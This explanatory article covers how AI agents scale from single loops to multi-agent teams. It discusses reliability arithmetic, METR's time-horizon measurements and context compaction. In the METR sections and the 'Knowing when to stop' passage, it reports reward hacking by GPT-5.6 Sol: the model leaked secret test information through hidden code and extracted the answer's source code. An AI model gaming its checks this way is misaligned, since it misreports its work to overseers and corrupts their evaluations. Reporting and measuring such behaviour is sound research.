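# From single AI agents to teams of agents: stages and the capabilities each one needs

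## What are the stages between one AI agent and many?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. If someone asks why a program crashes, a chatbot offers advice, whereas an agent opens the files, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that work in a shared environment and exchange information. Each has its own working memory, so one agent's findings reach the others only if something passes them on. Much research and commercial planning assumes that development runs from single agents working on small tasks towards groups working on projects too large for any one agent.

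Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no agreed definition of "agent", even between leading developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes agents by their outcome, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasises control, meaning that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. The loop is a narrower test, but anyone can check whether a piece of software has one.

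### One pass round the loop

Suppose a person gives an agent a folder of rainfall records from forty weather stations and asks which station's gauge went wrong, and when. The model only takes in and produces text, in units called tokens (words or pieces of words, which are also the units providers charge for), so it cannot open the folder. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. The harness puts together a prompt with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the question. The model produces a few lines of reasoning and then a request, in a fixed format, to list the files. The harness runs that command, gets back three file names, and adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, which completes one pass.

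The harness sends the whole text, now slightly longer, back to the model. The model requests the first rows of the readings. On the next pass, it writes a short program that compares each station with its neighbours, and the output shows one station's readings dropping by a third in a single month. It then requests the engineer's notes, which record that somebody moved the gauge under a tree. The model then writes an answer instead of another request, and the loop ends.

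ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division in OpenAI's coding agent. The model reasons at each step, while the harness runs commands, collects their output, manages permissions and decides when the loop is over. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) adds that the harness also manages the model's context, which matters a great deal for longer work because the prompt grows with every pass through the loop. Each model has a context window, which OpenAI defines as the most tokens the model can use in one call, including output. An agent can fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request. The harness must then drop old material or replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the agent loses some information either way.

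### The same thing in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, needed a description exact enough to compare one agent with several under equal conditions. They give each agent four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible actions (tool calls with their settings), a memory, and a decision function π that turns the history so far into the next action. Leaving out the label that says which agent is acting, step t of the loop is

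αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the history, α the action, E the environment and o the observation it returns. The sign ⊕ means "add to the end". The first history, h₀, contains only the task. In the rainfall case, α₀ is the request to list the files, o₀ is the three names, and h₁ is the question plus both. When the history outgrows the context window, the harness shortens it.

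Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, split the decision in two:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

The model first produces reasoning z given the history, then an action a given the history and z. Reasoning uses tokens but changes nothing in the world, so an agent can consider and discard a bad idea before acting on it.

Many tasks don't need a loop. Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when interaction raises the best expected score by a large enough fraction. They subtract the best expected score in a single pass from the best with interaction, divide the difference by the score with interaction, and check whether the result exceeds a threshold that depends on the task. If interaction succeeds 60% of the time and a single pass 15%, the ratio is 0.75. For the rainfall question it is close to 1, since a model that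 never opens the files can only guess among forty stations. Whether a task counts as agentic can change as models improve. Kim and colleagues expect that some software repairs that now take many steps may one day take a single pass.

The whole system can be written as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology (who can send messages to whom), and Ω is the orchestration policy. This policy is the set of rules for combining results, overruling an agent, keeping memory from one round to the next, and stopping. If A has one member, the system is single-agent, even if the agent criticises and rewrites its own drafts, because everything still happens in one loop. If A has two or more members, it is a multi-agent system.

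Kim and colleagues then vary C and Ω to get five architectures. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the maximum number of steps each may take, r the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of exchange between peers. The last column gives only the order of growth, so it can't be used to calculate exact amounts.

| Architecture | Who exchanges messages (C) | How results come together (Ω) | Model calls |
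|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | The agent gives its answer | k |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the reports without comparing them | nk + 1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator divides the task, checks and combines | rnk + r |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | Rounds of debate lead to a consensus | dnk + 1 |
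| Hybrid | An orchestrator and each agent, plus some pairs of agents | The orchestrator combines, after some direct exchange | rnk + r + p |

Suppose four agents each cover ten weather stations. In an independent arrangement, each agent reports on its own ten, and the aggregator combines the reports without checking them. If one agent mistakes a regional drought for ten broken gauges, the mistake ends up in the final answer. In a centralised system, the agent in charge, called the orchestrator, can notice that one report looks odd beside the other three and ask its author to check again. In a decentralised system, the four agents compare findings directly. This is manageable with four agents, which form six pairs, but forty agents form 780. An orchestrator with forty agents under it has only forty links to manage, though all messages must pass through it.

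Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing the work). An orchestrator coordinates when it splits up the task and communicates when it passes on a finding. In a debate among equals, agents use the same messages for both, which makes it harder to tell afterwards where the group went wrong. In their experiments, the ranking of the five changed with the task, and none was best on every task.

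### Five stages

An architecture describes how the parts of a system are connected, but not how long the work lasts or how much of it there is. Duration and volume make up much of the difference between answering a question and running a laboratory. The progression from one to the other can be divided into five stages.

The rainfall question belongs to the first stage, in which one agent works on a short, bounded task. The whole history fits in the context window, and a person can check the answer in a few minutes.

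In the second stage, one agent works for hours or days. For example, it might turn sixty years of records from a national network into a corrected dataset with a written report. Its history grows to many times the size of its context window, so the agent has to keep notes in files and find them again. It also needs a plan it can resume after interruptions. A wrong decision early on can spoil everything after it, so the agent needs a verifier along the way, meaning a test, a program or a judge that checks whether a result is correct.

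At the third stage, an agent starts subagents, each of which handles one part of the task, reports back and ends. The first benefit Anthropic lists in the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, is that a subagent keeps exploration out of the main agent's context. A subagent can read two hundred pages and return ten lines, and only those ten lines take up space in the main agent's context window. Subagents can also have fewer permissions or run on cheaper models. However, the main agent must trust the report without having seen the work behind it.

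The fourth stage is an orchestrated team on one project. Its members work at the same time on connected parts, as when several agents write code for the same program. This means two agents can edit the same file, or one can wait for a component that another has redesigned without telling it. Coordination overhead is the tokens and time a group uses to communicate, wait and merge work. Claude Code's version of this stage is called an "agent team". According to Anthropic, teammates message each other directly and can work from a shared task list, and the team uses more tokens than subagents do because each teammate is a separate instance of Claude.

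The fifth stage consists of long-lived peer agents with no fixed rank, each with its own task or goal. Together they form something like an organisation, in which no single agent holds the whole plan. Someone or some rule must still decide which project gets the computing budget, and decisions must stay on record after the agents that made them are gone.

| Stage | Planning | Memory | Checking | Coordination |
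|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short, bounded task | Choosing the next step | The context window is enough | A person or a test looks at the final answer | None |
| 2. One agent for hours or days | Dividing the goal and revising the plan as results arrive | Notes and files outside the window; summaries of old history | Tests along the way, before errors spread | Little, beyond questions to a person |
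| 3. An agent with subagents | Deciding what to hand over, and writing a clear brief | A fresh window for each subagent; only the report returns | The caller judges work it has not watched | Brief out, result back |
| 4. Orchestrated team | Cutting the project so that the parts fit, in a workable order | A shared record of tasks, decisions and current state | Tests of each part and of the assembled whole | Assigning, waiting, merging, settling clashes |
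| 5. Peer agents | Setting priorities with no central planner | Records that outlast any one agent | Agents check one another and need a way to end disputes | Negotiation, standing roles, shared budgets |

These stages are a way to organise the subject. Developers don't have to follow them in order, and real systems skip some stages and combine others. Claude Code's subagents belong to stage three, but they can message one another, a stage-five feature, if the main agent named them when it started them. Four agents that each answer a short question in parallel form a multi-agent system without the long-term memory of stage two. A person can also be the orchestrator, as when a researcher runs several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how many of the company's researchers run four or more at once, counting the subagents that those agents start.

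Published surveys don't agree on the order either. Liu and colleagues describe three layers: first planning, tool use and search by a single agent, then improvement through feedback and memory, then collective work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) has four steps and puts self-improvement last, after collaboration and tracing failures to their cause. It argues that the way agents collaborate determines which failures anyone can observe, a traced failure narrows down what to improve, and the improvements change how the agents collaborate. These dependencies form a loop more than a sequence. The two surveys differ partly because they cover different kinds of improvement. A single agent can learn from its own notes long before a team learns to reorganise itself.

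A higher stage also doesn't have to mean less human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, which can be another agent, and treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from what the agent can do. Its example is one agent handling the same research request at five levels of autonomy, with no change in capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise separates five levels of capability from the autonomy an organisation allows. A company could therefore require a person to approve every change made by a stage-four team, or let a stage-one agent work without supervision.

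### OpenAI's five levels

The best-known ladder with an organisation at the top came from OpenAI. In July 2024 the company showed its staff a scale of progress towards software that outperforms people, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
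2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organisation.

Bloomberg's fuller report, which TechCentral carried, describes level three as systems that can act on a user's behalf for several days. This level is stage two of the ladder above. At the time, OpenAI's executives placed the company at level one, close to level two, and considered the levels a work in progress.

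Level five doesn't fit well with the other four. Talking, reasoning, acting and inventing are kinds of ability, while "the work of an organisation" is largely an amount of work, and organisations differ enormously in what they need. A parcel-delivery firm can run for decades without inventing anything, so a large group of dependable but unoriginal agents might do its office work and reach level five without reaching level four. Conversely, one brilliant agent could make discoveries but be unable to keep a payroll going. If either can happen, the levels don't have to be reached in order, and a company's place on the scale is less informative than it seems.

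There is a partial answer to this. Doing an organisation's work may take an ability that the lower levels leave out, namely keeping many workers consistent with one another over months, and in that case level five is more than a larger helping of level three. But then the level ought to name that ability, and it doesn't. (The five stages are open to a milder form of the same complaint: the step from the first to the second is mostly a matter of length, and the later steps are changes of structure.)

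Other critics questioned the vocabulary. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the list doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI exists to build. She contrasted it with an earlier Google DeepMind scale, which rates how well a system performs, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The DeepMind scale has no level for organisations, so it avoids that confusion, but it also doesn't distinguish one agent from a thousand.

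### A research intern and an automated researcher

OpenAI has since given dates for more specific goals. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He preferred setting such goals to arguing again about AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded" in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

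OpenAI's description of the first goal, the intern, has changed little. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the intern would be a system that can be given tasks that would take a person a few days. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, which it defined as a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it. Some of that work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. One agent at stage two would be enough to meet this definition.

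The second goal is less clear than the first because descriptions of it have changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported Pachocki's original version as a fully autonomous researcher that runs its own projects. The goal sounded more modest by June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" by March 2028, alongside the company's own researchers. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher under human supervision, and Fortune (2026) understood this system to differ from the intern in that it could set its own research questions. A system that ran half of OpenAI's experiments on questions chosen by its staff would meet the June description but not the original October one.

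The idea that the researcher will be a group comes from the March interview. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven 2026, MIT Technology Review) describes the 2028 system as "a fully automated multi-agent research system" for problems too large or complex for people. In the interview, Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, which draws on the same interview, adds that he can imagine data centres eventually taking over the work of entire corporations, and that such a concentration of power worries him. Data centres doing the work of entire corporations would effectively be level five of the old scale. OpenAI's September definition of its goals doesn't specify how many agents the researcher will consist of, so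 a single agent that was good enough would satisfy it.

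## What lets one agent finish a long task?

A single agent that worked on a research problem for days would choose thousands of actions, and one bad choice could spoil the result. The simplest model divides a task into n steps and gives every step the same probability p of success. If the steps are independent and nothing repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

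The same formula gives the task length that an agent has an even chance of finishing, n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps at a 99% success rate per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore multiplies that length by ten, although a test of single steps would hardly show it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) is named after this effect.

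### Noticing and repairing errors

Suppose that an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step ends well rises from p to

p′ = p + (1 − p)c

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and catches and fixes a fraction c = 0.9 of its errors, its effective success rate per step, p′, is 0.999. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement it would get from making a tenth as many errors.

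The value of c depends on the kind of error. In the rainfall example, a program that crashes prints an error message, which the model can read and act on in the next pass. If the program instead treats inches as millimetres, it runs without crashing, and the agent discovers the error only if it compares the totals with another source, such as a published annual figure.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent reconsiders every step and spoils a correct one with probability f, the formula becomes p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c. With f at 1% and the other numbers as before, the agent finishes 100 steps 33% of the time, slightly less often than without any checking. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of catching most errors.

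*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgement in autonomous systems, notes that prompting real models to reconsider can spoil correct answers. It recommends that evaluations count spoiled answers as well as repaired errors. It also objects to deciding when a model should stop revising by using the true answer, which an agent at work doesn't have.

### How METR measures the length of a task

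Steps are hard to count in real work because two agents can reach the same result in very different ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. People typically make about four attempts at each task, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and for 29% of the tasks METR had to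 use an expert's estimate because it had no valid timings.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a logistic curve for each agent:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. P is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 7 and β = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the agent would succeed on about 73% of tasks half that long and 27% of tasks twice that long.

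A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

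### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. They put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to better reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. The first two correspond to p and c in the arithmetic above.

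METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The first five rows of the table come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. The last row comes from an evaluation that METR published in June 2026.

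| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (with cheating scored as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |

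The intervals grow because METR was running out of tasks that the newest models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. With so few long tasks, a small decision in the analysis can change the result considerably. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

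The difficulty was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

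METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. METR's new task set includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The first figure comes from the news site The Information.

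The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the earlier analysis with the human task times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the horizons were exact, equal ratios between them would not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

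There is also the question of what the tasks leave out. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially under a more holistic standard. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's scale with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. (The extrapolations rest on a general index of model ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.)

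### Is the risk of failure constant?

A horizon at 50% is little use to someone who needs work done reliably. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to get from one to the other. Ord, a philosopher, considered the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. If the hazard is the same in every minute, the probability of finishing a task of length t is

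S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is pⁿ again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Solving for t gives T × log₂(1/S), so the 80% horizon is about 0.32T and the 99% horizon about 0.0145T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would manage 80% reliability on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes.

Ord's constant-hazard formula, which predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, fits some models better than others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. For GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes on the older set of tasks. That ratio is 0.18, and the formula would have predicted an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The choice of formula matters more at higher reliability. A logistic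 curve through GPT-5's two points puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute, while Ord's formula gives two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

Later analysts tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the scale. When κ is 1, this is Ord's model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts the results. Hamilton found a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply a κ of about 0.67. In 2026 Ord dropped his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the hazard probably declines during a task. One possible reason is that an agent that has survived the first hour has probably understood what it is supposed to do.

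But Zhao proves that the curve can't establish this, because it mixes changes in the hazard during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common and each has a constant hazard, one with a half-life of 1 hour and the other of 16 hours. Average success falls to 50% at about 3 hours. At 8 hours it is 36%, whereas Ord's formula with T = 3 predicts 16%. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the hazard was falling, when in fact it is constant within each task and the tasks that remain solvable at 8 hours are the easier kind.

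METR's data show large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon of "about two hours" doesn't show this variation. Running an agent again won't help on the tasks it always fails.

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, four successful runs in a row are as likely as one successful run on a task four times as long, so the horizon for "four out of four" should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-out-of-four horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Both readings assume that the first hour of a ten-hour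 task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, since each task has only one length.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b, and must compute xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ for each k in turn. Every value is a single digit. The 24-step version is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in results on those steps must come from the rest of the longer task.

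Two open models did worse on the early steps of a task when more steps followed. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In one of the experiments with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they came last and 13.4% when more steps followed. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

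Further runs traced most of the effect in Qwen3-8B to the longer lists in the prompt, which lowered the score by 11.5 points, while asking for more values lowered it by 1.3. With gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more steps also hurt performance. These are small models doing sums in text, and an agent with tools would avoid the problem by writing a three-line program. Still, the experiment suggests that p doesn't depend on the agent alone. It can fall as n grows, and when it does, success rates on short tasks overestimate success on long ones. A crowded prompt can also hurt performance well before the context window is full.

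An agent's own mistakes can lower p too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*'s summary of such experiments, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3's accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed relatively stable when it reasoned before answering. Errors probably lead to more errors because the model chooses each action from a history that includes its past mistakes, and continues the pattern. If so, repairing an error early both saves the step and leaves a cleaner history for later steps.

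### Planning

A long task requires an agent to make a plan as well as carry it out. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The cause could be accumulated errors or bad plans. METR's time-horizon metric can't be used to distinguish the two because it is based only on whether each run succeeded.

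The difference shows up in the arithmetic. If the plan is sound with probability q, and the agent never revises it, the whole task succeeds with probability q × pⁿ. When q is 0.7, perfect execution still leaves the agent at 70%. A model that makes the same wrong assumption every time will also fail in every run, which is one possible reason for the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always failed. (Missing knowledge would leave the same pattern.)

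The larger rainfall project is to correct the records of a whole national network. The agent first has to break this goal into parts: collect the stations' histories, find sudden jumps in the readings, estimate corrections, apply them and test the result. It should be able to check each part separately. If it finds and corrects the jumps in a single step, a strange result could come from a mistake in either finding or correcting them.

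The parts also depend on each other, so the order of the work matters. The agent corrects a station by comparing it with its neighbours, which may have faults of their own. If it starts with a faulty neighbour, it will change a good station's data to match. An agent that goes through the files alphabetically can therefore ruin the dataset even if it carries out each correction perfectly. The agent has to start with the most trustworthy stations and work outwards.

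Suppose the agent then finds a memo showing that the whole network switched to a new type of gauge in 1987. Every station shifted at once, so comparing neighbours can't reveal the change. Nothing has crashed, and every step followed the plan. The agent has to recognise from the memo that its method won't work, find another source of comparison, and work out which finished parts it must redo. This is harder than repairing a step, because the fault lies in a decision made many passes earlier and the evidence for it may look like a minor detail.

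### Knowing when to stop

The loop ends when the model gives an answer, so the model decides whether the work is complete unless the harness or a person checks it separately. The model can stop too soon, for example after correcting the dataset but before testing it. It can also continue too long and spoil a good result, as with the false alarms above.

When an agent repeats a task until a result passes a check, the quality of that result depends heavily on the check. Suppose that half the agent's attempts are correct and the check approves 90% of correct results. If it also approves 30% of wrong ones, three-quarters of the results the agent submits will be correct. If it approves only 5% of wrong ones, the share rises to about 95%, with no change in the agent's ability. This assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. If the agent always fails a task, more attempts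 only make it more likely that a wrong result will pass.

Agents can also pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A harness that stopped at a passing score would have counted both runs as successes, so METR has to look for such cases separately.

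An agent has to judge the quality of its own work when no program can check the result, and current models are weak at this. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another METR task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of model capabilities.

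## How does an agent keep track of work that outgrows its memory?

An agent that works for days produces far more text than its model can read at once. Suppose each pass through its loop takes 30 seconds and adds 2,000 tokens to the history, mostly tool output. A context window of 200,000 tokens, the size of Claude Opus 4.5's, would fill in 50 minutes. A window of a million tokens could hold all of *War and Peace*, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), but the agent would fill it in a little over four hours, or about 17 times in three days.

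The agent therefore has to carry on without most of what it has read and done. In the project to correct a national network's rainfall records, it still needs some facts about the task, such as the network's change of gauges in 1987. It also needs to know which stations it has corrected, which one it is halfway through, and what it learned from failed attempts, for example that comparing neighbouring stations can't reveal the 1987 shift. The date of the gauge change stays true for the whole project, but a record of the agent's progress goes out of date within minutes. Lessons are easy to leave out of a summary because they are useful only when the agent is about to repeat a mistake.

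### Long inputs make models less reliable

A larger window postpones the overflow, but models tend to get worse as the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons. First, in a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, every token can draw on every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of pairs among which the model has to find the few that matter. Second, models see fewer long texts than short ones in training.

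Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable on longer inputs, even on simple tasks. jeybird248's *Literature Review* explains that Chroma separated length from difficulty by keeping the question and the sentence containing the answer the same while adding irrelevant text around them. Accuracy fell faster when the question resembled the answer less, and when the added text contained plausible wrong answers. An agent's history contains many plausible wrong answers, such as old versions of a file and results that a later test overturned.

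The size of the loss varies enormously between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median fall in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points. Three Llama models lost more than 25 points and one model lost nothing. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, extended their tests from 128,000 tokens to a million, and the average model's combined score fell by 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% and GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. (Some of this is plain overflow, since Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's window.)

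The newest models have recovered most of the loss in recall. A test called MRCR hides eight similar requests in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. The first three scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), and the last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September).

| Model | Length tested | MRCR score, eight requests |
|---|---|---|
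| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

But recall covers only the first of the agent's needs. *LEAPS* (2026) tested recall separately from state tracking (working out how things stand after a series of changes) and pattern learning (finding a rule from examples). As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall held fairly steady while state tracking declined smoothly. Pattern learning improved at first, because strong models could use the extra examples, and then declined. State tracking is difficult because the answer depends on a long chain of changes, and missing one makes the answer wrong.

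These three abilities correspond roughly to facts, the state of the work and lessons. An agent that has to work out from its history which stations it has finished relies on state tracking, but if it keeps a line reading "212 of 600 stations corrected", it only has to recall that line. Writing the state down is therefore worthwhile even when the whole history would fit in the context window.

### Compaction

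The simplest remedy is compaction, in which the loop continues from a summary σ(h) instead of the full history h. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops repetitive tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A milder form deletes only the raw results of old tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't reload summarised messages after compaction, even if the user later resumes the session.

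A perfect summary would lead to the same actions as the full history, now and at every later step. But the agent has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next", as Anthropic says of Claude. An agent that read the 1987 memo on the first morning, when it looked like a minor detail, might well leave it out of the summary.

Repeated compaction makes this worse. A job that fills 17 windows goes through 16 compactions. If each one keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, the detail has only a 44% chance of surviving all 16. Real losses are probably less uniform, since a detail that has survived several summaries is likely to look important to whoever writes the next one. The wording can also change a little each time. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, mention this drift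 as a reason to keep explicit records alongside the summaries.

Belcak and colleagues nevertheless found that frequent compaction does little damage. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of multi-step work, first with the full history and then with compaction at various thresholds, most of them between 8,000 and 36,000 tokens. Opus 4.5's scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Compaction at least halved the estimated cost, because each token is cheaper to generate when less text comes before it.

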